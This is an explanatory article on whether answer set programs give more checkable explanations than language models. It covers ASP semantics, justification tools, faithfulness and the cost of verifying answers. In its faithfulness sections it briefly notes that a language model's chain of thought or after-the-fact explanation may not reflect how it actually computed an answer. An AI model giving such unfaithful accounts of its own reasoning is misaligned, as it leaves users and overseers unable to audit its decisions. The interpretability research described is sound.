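# Are explanations from logic programs easier to check than those from neural language models?

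## What is being claimed, and what makes an explanation checkable?

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming in which a person writes facts and if-then rules, and a general-purpose program called a solver works out which conclusions fit them. In *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, Fandinno and Schulz (2018) mention uses in biology, medicine and music composition, and describe its use at the Italian seaport of Gioia Tauro to divide employees into teams that met the port's requirements and respected everyone's shifts.

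The rules of such a program are written in a file that anyone can open, so advocates of ASP hold that its answers come with reasons an outsider can check. They contrast ASP with language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Language models can also give reasons, often fluent ones, but people dispute whether anyone can check those reasons in the same way.

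### The claim

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list 16 capabilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where errors have serious consequences. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a long project to write human common sense in logic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist. Explanation comes first on their list. By their definition, a trustworthy system can recount the reasoning behind any answer. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should get increasingly basic reasons, ending in first principles and given facts, and every fact or rule of thumb used should have a recorded source. They concede that people seldom hold one another to this standard except in science and in major decisions, such as those about a family's health care or finances.

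Lenat and Marcus used Cyc as their example of a system that can explain its reasoning. Its knowledge base holds tens of millions of handwritten assertions in a formal language, and its reasoner returns a step-by-step trace of each argument, including the origin of every fact and rule used. They wrote that language models cannot soundly explain how they reached a conclusion or what knowledge the intermediate steps rest on, and are therefore unfit for work where somebody has to audit the result, such as medical decisions. The wrong answers they quote come from 2023 chatbots and do not show how current ones perform. Their criticism of the explanations does not depend on those errors, though, since a system may answer well and still explain its answer poorly.

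Cyc is proprietary, and it is not an ASP system. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to s(CASP), an open-source ASP system that starts from a query, works backwards through the rules and returns a justification with its answer. They argue that explanation is built into s(CASP) because it must construct a proof to produce any answer. A user can also ask a language model to explain its answer, but in their view the explanation may fit a different solution or be fabricated. As a commercial example, they cite a guide to the delivery of the drug clozapine, which the Finnish company Forsante built on s(CASP) and which is certified under the European Union's medical device rules.

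Tudor and colleagues sum up their case in a table that rates Cyc, deep learning (the family of methods that includes language models) and s(CASP) on the 16 requirements plus two of their own. For explanation, Cyc and s(CASP) get a tick and deep learning gets a cross. Overall, s(CASP) gets 17 ticks out of 18, with analogy only "partially accomplished", and deep learning gets four. These marks are the authors' own judgements. The table reports no experiment or scoring rule, and two of the raters, Joaquin Arias and Gopal Gupta, helped to create s(CASP). Some marks also seem to conflict with the rest of the paper. Cyc gets crosses for speed and breadth of knowledge while s(CASP) gets ticks for both, yet the conclusion lists faster execution and a store of common sense like Cyc's as work that s(CASP) still needs.

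Other researchers who work on symbolic systems are more cautious. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey from Ericsson Research, that modern symbolic systems can hardly be called explainable just because they are symbolic, though they suspect that such systems are easier to understand at first sight than machine learning. They recommend that anyone designing an explanation start from what its recipient will do with it. An auditor wants to find out whether something has gone wrong, and seeing exactly what an ASP system works with helps the auditor do that.

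### One rule and one patient

Suppose that a clinic gives penicillin to patients with a certain infection unless they are allergic to it. In ASP, with one patient on the books, that takes two lines:

```
infection(ana).
give(P) :- infection(P), not allergic(P).
```

The top line is a fact, that Ana has the infection. The line below it is a rule, with the conclusion on the left and the conditions on the right. The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital `P` stands for any patient. The rule means that P should be given penicillin if P has the infection and `not allergic(P)` holds.

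That `not` is weaker than negation in ordinary logic, where somebody would have to establish that Ana is not allergic. In ASP, `not allergic(ana)` holds as soon as the program gives no way to derive `allergic(ana)`. This is called default negation, and it relies on the convention of treating whatever one cannot derive as false. Reiter (1977) named this convention the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. In Reiter's example, a clerk who finds no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in an airline database concludes that there is none.

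The convention saves a lot of writing. In Reiter's example of a school with four teachers and three students, four entries record who teaches whom, and recording who does not teach whom would take eight more. But he warns that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain. It is unsafe when the database's owner does not know whether a particular teacher has a particular student.

ASP also has a stricter negation, for statements that the program can show to be false. A clinic that wanted a negative allergy test on file before treatment could use this negation in its rule. Lenat and Marcus's requirement on deduction includes the same distinction between failing to conclude something and concluding that it is false.

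Before it searches for solutions, a typical solver grounds the program, which means that it replaces the variables with every applicable constant. Here the only constant is `ana`, so grounding yields one instance of the rule:

```
give(ana) :- infection(ana), not allergic(ana).
```

A thousand patients would yield a thousand instances. (s(CASP) is unusual in skipping this step.)

A solution of the program is an answer set: a set of statements that satisfies all the rules and in which the rules support every statement. Making this exact takes some care because of a circle. To know which rules apply, one has to know what the program cannot derive, and to know that, one has to have applied the rules. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, found a way out in 1988, and Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, a survey of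 explanation methods, still use their definition. Guess a candidate set M, then simplify the grounded program as if the guess were right:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition `not B` where B is in M.
2. Delete all conditions of the form `not B` from the rules that remain.

The simplified program, called the reduct, contains no negation, so its consequences are easy to compute by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly M, then M is an answer set.

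Take the guess {`infection(ana)`, `give(ana)`}. The statement `allergic(ana)` is not in it, so step 1 deletes nothing. Step 2 strikes the condition `not allergic(ana)` from the rule, which leaves this reduct:

```
infection(ana).
give(ana) :- infection(ana).
```

The fact and the shortened rule let us derive exactly `infection(ana)` and `give(ana)`. This set equals the guess, so the guess is an answer set.

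The next guess, {`infection(ana)`} alone, does not contain `allergic(ana)` either, so the reduct is the same as before. The reduct's consequences are again `infection(ana)` and `give(ana)`. The guess fails because it leaves out `give(ana)`, which follows from the rules once the guess is accepted.

The guess {`infection(ana)`, `allergic(ana)`} fails even though it breaks no rule. Ana is allergic on this guess, so the rule for penicillin does not apply, and the set is consistent with the program in classical logic. But step 1 deletes the rule, which leaves only the fact `infection(ana)` in the reduct. Nothing there yields an allergy, so the guess contains an unsupported statement. Three statements can occur in this program, so there are eight candidates. The other five also fail: four lack `infection(ana)`, which every reduct yields, and the set of all three statements again contains an unsupported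 allergy. The program therefore has exactly one answer set, in which Ana gets penicillin.

Then a nurse adds a line to the file:

```
allergic(ana).
```

The old answer set no longer passes. Its reduct still contains the shortened rule but now also contains the new fact, so the consequences include `allergic(ana)`, which the old set lacks. The set {`infection(ana)`, `allergic(ana)`}, which failed before, now passes because step 1 deletes the penicillin rule and leaves the two facts, which match the guess exactly. Adding a fact has removed the recommendation. This can happen in ASP but not in classical logic, where a new premise never removes an old conclusion, and it makes ASP well suited to rules with exceptions. It also means that an explanation of `give(ana)` has to mention what is absent from the file as well as what is in it.

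A program can have several answer sets or none. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, an owner will sell an old donkey unless it is a musician, and the donkey is a musician unless the owner sells it. This program has two answer sets, one for each outcome. The one-rule program `p :- not p` has none, because the rule derives p if p is left out, but is removed if p is included, leaving nothing to derive it. A question such as "why will the owner sell the donkey?" therefore makes sense only relative to a particular answer set.

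Even then, the answer set does not contain the reason. Solvers work by guessing and checking, and Fandinno and Schulz observe that the immediate answer to "why is this a solution?" is that it meets the definition of one, which explains nothing to a patient or a judge. Ana's program is small enough that a reader can find the reason by reading it. For larger programs, researchers have written separate tools that build a justification, which is a tree or graph of the facts, rules and assumptions behind one statement.

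### Where a language model's answer comes from

A language model has no such file of rules. It is a layered network of numerical operations with a very large number of adjustable values, which training tunes until the network predicts text well. To answer a question, the network takes the text so far, computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. No programmer writes down how it should add numbers or weigh symptoms. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that models learn their own strategies during training. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations a model performs for every word, and the developers initially can't decipher them.

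Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because each sentence becomes part of the input for what follows. But the chain is still output, and the computation behind each word takes place in the network's internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes the visible chain as a verbalisation of this internal flow of information, one that may omit or distort things that influenced the answer. If a user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model generates that text by the same process.

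A language model given Ana's record might well write, "Ana has the infection and her record shows no allergy, so she should get penicillin." An ASP tool could print the same sentence. A reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which system produced it. "Checking" it could also mean at least four different things.

### Four things to check

**Validity** is the narrowest of them. An explanation is valid if its conclusion follows from the stated premises. For example, clinic software with a faulty inference step might take two true statements, that allergic patients never get penicillin and that Ben did not get penicillin, and conclude that Ben is allergic. Its log records exactly this step, so the explanation accurately reports what the software did and is easy to read. But the conclusion does not follow, because Ben may not have had an infection.

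In ASP, a conclusion may depend on an assumption as well as on facts and rules. In classical logic, Ana's infection and the penicillin rule imply only that she gets penicillin or is allergic. Recommending penicillin also requires the assumption `not allergic(ana)`. Stating this assumption in the explanation makes the step valid and lets readers check the premise on which Ana's safety depends.

**The truth of the premises** is a separate matter that logic cannot settle. Suppose the laboratory swapped two samples and the infection belongs to another patient. The fact `infection(ana)` is in the file and the rule applies, so the derivation of `give(ana)` is valid. The justification reports the rule and the fact that the system really used, and a nurse can easily follow it and compare the label on the sample. But the recommendation is wrong because Ana doesn't have the infection. A missing allergy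 record would also lead to a wrong recommendation, because under the closed-world assumption the system treats an unrecorded allergy as no allergy.

Premises can also be true only most of the time. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Cyc-style reasoning concludes that the person is smiling, from rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Lenat and Marcus call this reasoning completely sound, but because each rule has exceptions, they call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. They add that errors become more likely when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. They report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step in such a chain held 99 times out of 100, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37 percent of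 the time.

An explanation is **faithful** if it describes what actually produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and describes a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case.

Suppose a language model gives 94 as the sum of 36 and 58, and explains that 6 and 8 make 14, so you write 4 and carry 1, and that 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9. Every step is correct and easy to check, but the model may have computed the sum another way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes an addition module inside a model that computes several remainders at once, such as those left when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, and then combines them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three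 mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposes that they add by manipulating that helix. In either kind of model, the explanation about carrying would be correct arithmetic but would not describe how the model got its answer.

Someone who only wants to know the sum of 36 and 58 doesn't need a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes how the system reached its answer, because a valid argument from true premises establishes its conclusion wherever the argument came from. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to predict how the system will behave on the next case, or to learn whether a decision rested on something it should not have, such as a patient's ability to pay. Anthropic says it studies the internals of its models for a related reason, so that people can check whether a model deserves their trust.

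Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to establish for a neural network. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models. The question of faithfulness also applies to logic programs. According to Eiter and colleagues, most explanation methods for ASP have to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to an answer set after the solver has found it.

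**Whether a person can do the checking** depends on the reader as much as on the explanation. Suppose Cyc recommends a treatment and supplies one of its hundred-step arguments. Even if every step is valid, every rule it cites is true without exception, and the trace records exactly what the reasoner did, a doctor with ten minutes between patients cannot check it. Each step may cite a general rule from a collection of tens of millions, and although Cyc can turn its logic into English, Lenat and Marcus call the result somewhat stilted. They require explanations to be as concise as appropriate and to leave out what the user already knows. For ASP, Eiter and colleagues list concise explanations of large programs among the open problems, along with a shortage of tools that people without technical training can use.

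## How does an answer-set program justify an answer?

s(CASP) is the most direct of the tools that pick out the rules behind an answer, because its search for an answer already has the form of an argument. Most solvers look for complete answer sets, whereas s(CASP) tries to prove a single query, such as whether Ana should get penicillin. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* and call the record of a successful proof a justification tree.

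### Working backwards from a query

Given the query `give(ana)`, s(CASP) looks for a rule with a matching conclusion. It finds the penicillin rule, sets `P` to `ana`, and has two conditions to prove. `infection(ana)` is a fact, so that branch of the tree ends there. `not allergic(ana)` takes more work, because s(CASP) has to show that every way of proving `allergic(ana)` fails.

For this it uses extra rules, known as dual rules, which its compiler derives from the program before the search begins. The compiler treats the rules for a statement as a complete list of the ways to make it true, in line with the closed-world assumption. The statement is therefore false exactly when every rule on the list fails, and a rule fails when at least one of its conditions fails. Suppose the clinic's file gave two routes to an allergy, a bad reaction in the past or a positive skin test that no specialist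 has since cleared:

```
allergic(P) :- reaction(P).
allergic(P) :- positive_test(P), not cleared(P).
```

Ruling out an allergy means ruling out both routes. In simplified notation, the dual rules are:

```
not allergic(P) :- not route1(P), not route2(P).
not route1(P) :- not reaction(P).
not route2(P) :- not positive_test(P).
not route2(P) :- positive_test(P), cleared(P).
```

The tree for `not allergic(ana)` then shows why each possible derivation of `allergic(ana)` fails. For example, the file might contain no reaction for Ana, and it might contain a clearance as well as a positive test. In the original two-line program, no rule or fact establishes that anyone is allergic, so `not allergic(ana)` holds with no derivations to rule out.

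Sometimes a proof leads back to the statement it started from. s(CASP) then counts the negations in the loop. If the number is odd, the proof fails, because the statement would hold only if it did not hold. If the number is even and above zero, the proof succeeds and s(CASP) marks the repeated statement as assumed. A loop with no negation gives no support. In an example from Fandinno and Schulz, s holds if t does and t holds if s does, and the answer sets contain neither because nothing outside the loop supports them.

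Programs can also contain constraints, which are rules that have no conclusion and forbid a combination of statements. After proving the query, s(CASP) proves that its answer breaks no constraint and adds that proof to the tree. Arias and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who each day either goes to the opera or stays home, and who always stays home on Mondays. When asked which days Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) returns any day except Monday. They then add a constraint against taking a baby to the opera and the fact that a friend brings her baby on Tuesday. The new answer also excludes Tuesday, and the tree contains the reason for excluding it.

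Bob's program also shows that s(CASP) needs only a small part of an answer set. When Arias and colleagues ran the version without the baby in clingo, a widely used solver that grounds its programs, they got 64 answer sets, because Bob has a free choice on each of six days. s(CASP) returned one partial answer set containing only what supports the query.

### From the tree to English

A justification tree is still code, and few doctors read code. s(CASP) translates it with fixed templates. The symbol `:-` becomes "because", the comma becomes "and", and `not` becomes "there is no evidence that". Where the proof closed an even loop, the text has "it is assumed that". Programmers can improve on the generic wording by attaching a sentence pattern to each kind of statement:

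```
#pred give(P) :: '@(P:patient) should get penicillin'.
#pred infection(P) :: '@(P:patient) has the infection'.
#pred allergic(P) :: '@(P:patient) is allergic to penicillin'.
```

These patterns turn Ana's tree into "the patient ana should get penicillin, because the patient ana has the infection, and there is no evidence that the patient ana is allergic to penicillin." The prose is clumsy, but each clause corresponds to one node of the tree, and the same tree always produces the same text.

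The solver does not check the patterns. In the opera example, the generic translation is that there is no evidence that Bob stays at home. Arias and colleagues replace it with a pattern that says Bob "does not stay at home". The change is harmless there, but in a clinic the same kind of pattern would turn "no allergy on file" into "not allergic", and the nurse would no longer see that somebody ought to ask.

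### Why does the owner sell the donkey?

The differences between tools show up best when a program leaves something open. One such program is Eiter and colleagues' example of the old donkey, which they borrowed from the Grimms' tale of the Bremen Town Musicians. Here it is in full:

```
sold(D) :- donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D).
musician(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D).
old(D) :- donkey(D), age(D,A), A > 10.
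donkey(d).
age(d,25).
```

The only donkey, d, is 25, so every answer set contains `donkey(d)`, `age(d,25)` and `old(d)`. `sold(d)` and `musician(d)` may each be true or false, which gives four guesses to test with the reduct.

Suppose the guess is that the owner sells the donkey and the donkey is not a musician. Because the guess contains `sold(d)`, step 1 deletes the musician rule. Step 2 removes `not musician(d)` from the sale rule, which now requires only an old donkey. The reduct yields `sold(d)` but not `musician(d)`, as guessed, so the guess is an answer set. If the guess is instead that the donkey is a musician and is not sold, step 1 deletes the sale rule, and step 2 leaves the musician rule requiring only a donkey. The reduct yields `musician(d)` but not `sold(d)`, so this guess is an answer set too. The other two possible guesses fail. If the guess contains both statements, step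 1 deletes both rules and the reduct yields neither statement. If it contains neither, both rules lose their negative conditions and the reduct yields both statements. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets.

Now give s(CASP) the query `sold(d)`. It picks the sale rule and proves that d is a donkey and is old. To prove `not musician(d)`, it has to make the musician rule fail, which requires either that d is not a donkey or that `sold(d)` holds. Since d is a donkey, only `sold(d)` remains, and that is the query itself. The loop runs through two negations, one in each rule, so the proof succeeds. In outline, the tree is:

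```
sold(d)
  donkey(d)            fact
  old(d)
    donkey(d)          shown above
    age(d,25)          fact
  not musician(d)
    donkey(d)          shown above
    sold(d)            assumed
```

This is partly circular, but the assumption only rules out the musician. The sale still depends on the sale rule and on the donkey being old. If d were five years old, assuming the sale would not help, because `old(d)` would fail.

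*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023) introduces xASP2, a tool that explains an existing answer set. It first works out which statements are true or false without any guessing. In this example, that establishes that `d` is a donkey, what its age is and that it is old, but not whether it is sold or is a musician. The tool then looks for a minimal set of undecided statements that it must assume false to derive the rest of the answer set, and finds `musician(d)`. In its graph, `sold(d)` depends on `donkey(d)`, `old(d)` and the assumption that `d` is not a musician, which has a different colour to mark it as an assumption.

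A third tool, xclingo, links `sold(d)` to `donkey(d)` and `old(d)` and stops there. The negative condition does not appear.

Nothing in the program requires the owner to sell the donkey. The rules permit a solution with a sale and a solution with a musician, and the user happens to be looking at the first. The trees from s(CASP) and xASP2 at least contain an assumption where a fact or a rule should be, so an attentive reader can notice that the sale was not required. A reader of xclingo's explanation would naturally conclude that the donkey's age made the sale necessary.

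Even when s(CASP) marks a step as assumed, a different outcome may not have been possible. Suppose the owner adds a constraint that no donkey over 21 may be a musician. This removes the musician answer set, so the sale is unavoidable. s(CASP) still proves `sold(d)` through the same loop and still marks it as assumed, with a check of the constraint added at the end. To find out whether there was a choice, the reader has to run the opposite query, `musician(d)`. It succeeds in the original program, with a tree that mirrors the one for the sale, and fails once the constraint is added.

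As the two successful queries show, a positive answer from s(CASP) establishes that the statement holds in at least one answer set. A clinic that acts on `give(ana)` presumably wants it to hold in all of them. Eiter and colleagues describe how to prove this by adding a constraint that forbids the statement and showing that no answer set remains. Forbidding `sold(d)` in the original program still leaves the musician answer set, so the sale does not follow from the rules.

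Programmers can spare their readers some of this detective work by writing the choice openly. ASP has choice rules for the purpose:

```
{sold(D); musician(D)} = 1 :- donkey(D).
```

For every donkey, this rule makes exactly one of the two statements true, and an explanation that cites it shows the reader that there was an alternative. Eiter and colleagues' version with an "or" rule keeps the age requirement by adding a constraint against selling a donkey that is not old. According to their comparison of tools, xASP2 and xclingo accept choice rules, but s(CASP) does not.

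### What counts as a reason

xclingo leaves out the musician on purpose. Its designers hold a different view of what a reason is, and Fandinno and Schulz's survey shows that such disagreements run through the whole field.

Off-line justifications, from which xASP2 was developed, include every step and treat false statements much like true ones. They justify a true statement by a rule whose conditions hold, and a false one by showing that every rule for it fails or that no such rule exists. If neither explains why a statement is false, the justification graph ends in a node labelled "assume".

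Argumentation-based justifications present the same material as a dispute. An argument for a statement consists of the facts and negative premises used in its derivation, and it attacks any argument that relies on the statement being false. The argument for the sale relies on the donkey not being a musician, so the argument that it is a musician attacks it. That second argument relies on there being no sale, so the argument for the sale attacks it in return. Both answer sets give the same arguments and attacks, but the argument for the sale wins in the one with the sale and loses in the other. These justifications omit intermediate conclusions such as `old(d)`, but they show the reader the rival outcome and what it would rest on, which is more than the word "assume" conveys.

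Causal justifications include only what helped to produce the result. Fandinno and Schulz give the example of Suzy, who pulls a trigger, which ignites gunpowder, which propels a bullet that kills Billy. A careful program would give these rules exceptions for wet gunpowder and bulletproof vests. But they observe that it would be odd to say that Billy died because the gunpowder was not wet. Causal justifications therefore treat the absence of an exception as normal and leave it out.

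xclingo takes the same attitude but uses support graphs, which Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, define for an answer set as a whole. Each true statement gets one rule that produced it, with arrows from the statements that the rule needed. No rule may produce two statements. An explanation is a support graph without circles. A causal justification collects all the alternative derivations of a statement into one expression, whereas a support graph commits to one derivation and uses it wherever the statement recurs.

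Cabalar and Muñiz defend the omission of negative conditions with the example of a lamp that is on because somebody pressed the switch. A full explanation would add that no fuse has blown, the bulb is not broken and there is no blackout, and would have to explain each of these too. In *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs* (2023), which presents the current version of xclingo, they add that a full explanation of why a lamp is still on after 100 time steps may describe all the ways in which nobody switched it off.

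In other programs, the most informative reasons are in the negative conditions. Fandinno and Schulz discuss a system for eye doctors that recommends a lens implant for Peter, who is short-sighted. With only the positive conditions, the explanation is that Peter is short-sighted, which would support glasses, contact lenses or laser surgery equally well. The program recommends the implant because it rejects the other three: glasses because Peter likes sports, contact lenses because he is afraid to touch his eyes, and surgery because he is a student without rich parents.

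Arias and colleagues compared the two styles on a larger medical program, which encodes nearly 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. For a patient who should get ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs, both s(CASP) and an earlier version of xclingo traced the recommendation to the stage of the disease and a measurement of heart function. Only s(CASP) also reported that there was no evidence of a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling, or that the patient was pregnant or planning to be. The comparison comes from s(CASP)'s own developers, but the difference follows from xclingo's design. It is a serious difference for somebody checking a prescription, because a missing entry in the patient's record is one of the most likely reasons for such a program to go wrong, and an explanation that leaves out negative conditions doesn't prompt the doctor to look for one.

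Cabalar and Muñiz would reply that negative information belongs in the answer to another kind of question, such as why the lamp is not off. xclingo does not yet answer such questions.

### Why this and not that?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Eiter and colleagues cite Tim Miller, who reviewed social science research on explanation and argued that a why-question is best read as "why this and not that?" Answers to such questions are called contrastive explanations.

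The method that Eiter and colleagues describe searches for a changed program that has an answer set containing the alternative instead of the actual outcome. The changed program should keep as many of the original rules as possible and may add facts only from a list fixed in advance. The explanation then draws on the rules that led to the actual outcome, the rules that would have led to the alternative, and the rules that had to be removed.

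Take the donkey program with the age limit for musicians, which is this constraint:

```
:- musician(D), age(D,A), A > 21.
```

A user asks why the owner sells the donkey when it could have been a musician, and treats the facts as fixed, so the donkey cannot be made younger. Dropping the age limit, which is a constraint in the program, is enough to bring back the musician answer set. The explanation is that the rules on old donkeys led to the sale, and that without the age limit the musician rule could have applied instead. A user who dislikes the outcome now knows which rule to dispute. s(CASP)'s tree for the sale also contains the age limit, but only among the checks at the end.

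The definition gives an unusually clear result when the same question is asked of the original program, which has no age limit. That program already has an answer set in which the donkey is a musician, so the list of rules that must be removed to allow this alternative is empty. The survey names no software that implements this method.

Why-not provenance, which comes from database research, also expresses reasons as changes to a program. Fandinno and Schulz apply it to two rules with the same structure as the donkey example, p if not q and q if not p. Here p becomes certain if somebody adds it as a fact, or removes the rule for q while keeping the rule for p and not adding q as a fact. Every way of making p certain requires an edit, so here too the program as it stands does not settle whether p is true.

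### Is the justification what the solver did?

Tudor and colleagues argue that explanation is built into s(CASP). This is a claim about faithfulness, and it is largely right. The justification tree is the path of the successful proof, so every step in it is one the system took.

The tree accurately reports one proof, but it omits failed attempts. Where several reasons would do, s(CASP) gives only one, which keeps the tree short. The tree is therefore an unreliable guide to what the program would answer if the facts changed. Peter's program has two grounds for rejecting laser surgery: he is short of money, and he is getting corrective lenses, which excludes surgery. The tree gives only the first. If his parents were rich, the program would have two answer sets, one with surgery and one with the implant, but a reader of the tree might infer that Peter would have surgery.

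People also edit justifications before showing them to readers. s(CASP) offers several levels of detail, and xclingo lets programmers mute statements. Cabalar and Muñiz show why this can be useful with a database of celebrity weddings. Their program classes a person as single if it cannot show that the person is married, and it identifies people only from the list of weddings. The unedited explanation is that Brad is single because he wed Angelina in 2014. This reports the derivation accurately but is absurd as a reason, so they mute the step. The edit is sensible, but a reader who sees only the edited explanation has to trust whoever edited it.

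The argument for built-in explanation also applies only to some programs. According to Eiter and colleagues, s(CASP) lacks choice rules, rules with "or" in the conclusion, sums and other aggregates, and preferences among solutions. A port drawing up a roster, or looking for the best one, would probably use several of these features, and would run a solver such as clingo.

Such solvers assign truth values to grounded statements and revise the assignment when it leads to a contradiction, rather than reasoning from a query. Arias and colleagues remark that these procedures do not match how people perceive reasoning. A justification therefore has to be computed separately, and two tools do this using only the result of the original search. *exp(ASPc)* (2021) presents a tool that takes the finished answer set, reconstructs the grounded rules, finds a minimal set of assumptions and draws a graph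 from them. xclingo writes a second ASP program that takes the list of true statements as input and selects a rule to account for each of them. The second program's answer sets correspond one to one with the possible explanations.

A reconstructed justification omits the history of the search, including the order of the guesses and the dead ends. Suppose that a port's program permits two rosters, and the solver returns the one in which Carla works every night shift. A justification can show that this roster follows from the rules and certain assumptions, but not whether the order of the names in the file influenced which roster the solver found. If Carla suspects that the system always gives her the night shifts, she cannot use the justification to find out. The omission matters much less when the program has only one answer set, because every correct solver must return that set whatever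 path it takes.

The explanation that xclingo reconstructs is still connected to the answer, because clingo's result must satisfy the rules xclingo cites in order to be an answer set. A language model may explain a sum by describing how it carried digits, even if it never carried any.

A reconstructed explanation can still be valid, because whether a conclusion follows does not depend on how anyone found it. Cabalar and Muñiz prove this for support graphs in two steps. First, they show that every answer set has an explanation. The construction starts with no statements and repeatedly applies any rule in the reduct whose conditions are already in place and whose conclusion is missing. Each new statement rests on earlier ones, so no circle can form, and the process stops with exactly the answer set. Second, they show that if no rule in the program has "or" in its conclusion, any set that satisfies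 all the rules and has an explanation without circles is an answer set. This holds because the explanation breaks down into chains of ordinary if-then steps in the reduct, which derive every statement in the set. Someone who has the program, the set and the graph can therefore confirm the answer without knowing anything about the search.

The restriction on "or" matters because a set can have an explanation without being an answer set. In a program with just two rules, "a or b" and "a or c", the set {a, b} satisfies both rules and has an explanation in which the first rule produces b and the second produces a. It is not an answer set, because a alone would satisfy both rules. For programs like this, a checker also has to confirm that no smaller set satisfies the rules.

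The proof also concerns the graph together with the program and the complete answer set, but xclingo doesn't print all of these. Its explanation of the sale goes from the donkey being old to `sold(d)`. That step is invalid as printed because the sale rule has another condition. To check it, a reader has to open the program, find `not musician(D)` in the rule, and confirm that `musician(d)` is not in the answer set.

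## What can a machine check, and at what cost?

A computer can do the checking that xclingo leaves to its reader, using only the program and the proposed answer set. It doesn't need an explanation, because the definition of an answer set also gives a procedure for testing one.

### Testing a solution and finding one

For a ground program in which no rule has "or" in its conclusion, the test goes as follows:

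1. Build the reduct for the proposed set, which leaves only rules without negative conditions.
2. Beside each remaining rule, write how many of its conditions still lack a derivation.
3. Start from the facts. For each new statement, lower the number beside every rule that has it as a condition. When a number reaches zero, add that rule's conclusion.
4. When nothing new appears, compare the result with the proposed set. Accept the set if the two match and no constraint forbids it.

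The computer handles each condition only a few times, so doubling the length of a program roughly doubles the time needed to check it. Such a test runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

Finding an answer set is much harder than checking one. If 100 statements are open, there are 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. Solvers avoid looking at most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every program. Deciding whether a ground program without "or" has an answer set is NP-complete. A computer can therefore test a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be tested in polynomial time. A hospital could leave the search to a large, complicated solver and test the result with a checker of a few dozen lines.

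Rules with "or" make both tasks harder. A checker also has to confirm that no smaller subset of the candidate satisfies the rules, and a candidate with 100 statements has about 10^30 such subsets. This check is coNP-complete. One smaller subset that satisfies the rules proves a candidate wrong, but no known kind of short evidence proves every correct candidate right. Deciding whether an answer set exists becomes Σ₂ᴾ-complete, because the solver has to guess a set that passes this harder check. *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a move from the first to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP and coNP.

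These costs refer to the ground program, which can be far longer than the program as written. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, a rule about one patient has 1,000 instances. A rule about two patients who share a room can have a million, and a rule about three can have a billion. Grounders leave out many instances that can never apply, but the ground program can still be too large. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) ran clingo on 515 problem instances, with 8 gigabytes of memory and an hour for each. It ran out of memory on 30, all from one family of problems, and out of time on two.

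### When there is no solution to test

Suppose the port's solver reports that no roster meets all the requirements. Then there is no answer set to run the test on. Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues regard answer sets as more or less self-explanatory, but they call ASP systems black boxes when a program has no answer set, because the systems report only that none exists.

A claim that a roster is the best one has the same problem. ASP programmers can use rules called weak constraints to penalize undesirable outcomes, and the solver then looks for an answer set with the lowest total penalty. Anyone can test the roster it returns and add up the penalties. But the claim that no other roster has a lower total concerns all the answer sets that the solver did not return.

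Negative results matter even to a clinic that only asks about Ana, because you prove that `give(ana)` holds in every answer set by forbidding it and showing that no answer set remains. Eiter and colleagues point out that many other questions users ask about ASP programs reduce to asking why a program has no answer set.

Checking such a claim requires a certificate, a record that lets an independent program confirm the result without relying on the solver. SAT solvers, which work on propositional logic, have long produced certificates by logging their inferences as they run, and their annual competition requires them to do so. Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues adapted this practice to ASP in a format called ASP-DRUPE.

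A roster for one night with two employees shows how it works:

```
{works(carla)}.
{works(dan)}.
:- not works(carla), not works(dan).   % 1
:- works(dan), not works(carla).       % 2
:- works(carla), not works(dan).       % 3
:- works(carla), works(dan).           % 4
```

The top two lines leave open whether Carla and Dan work. The constraints require that somebody works, that neither works without the other, and that they do not work together. No single constraint determines who works, so the solver has to guess. If it guesses that Carla is off, constraint 1 forces Dan to work, which violates constraint 2. The solver therefore writes "Carla works" in its log. Constraint 3 now forces Dan to work too, which violates constraint 4. The solver has no guesses left, so it writes "contradiction".

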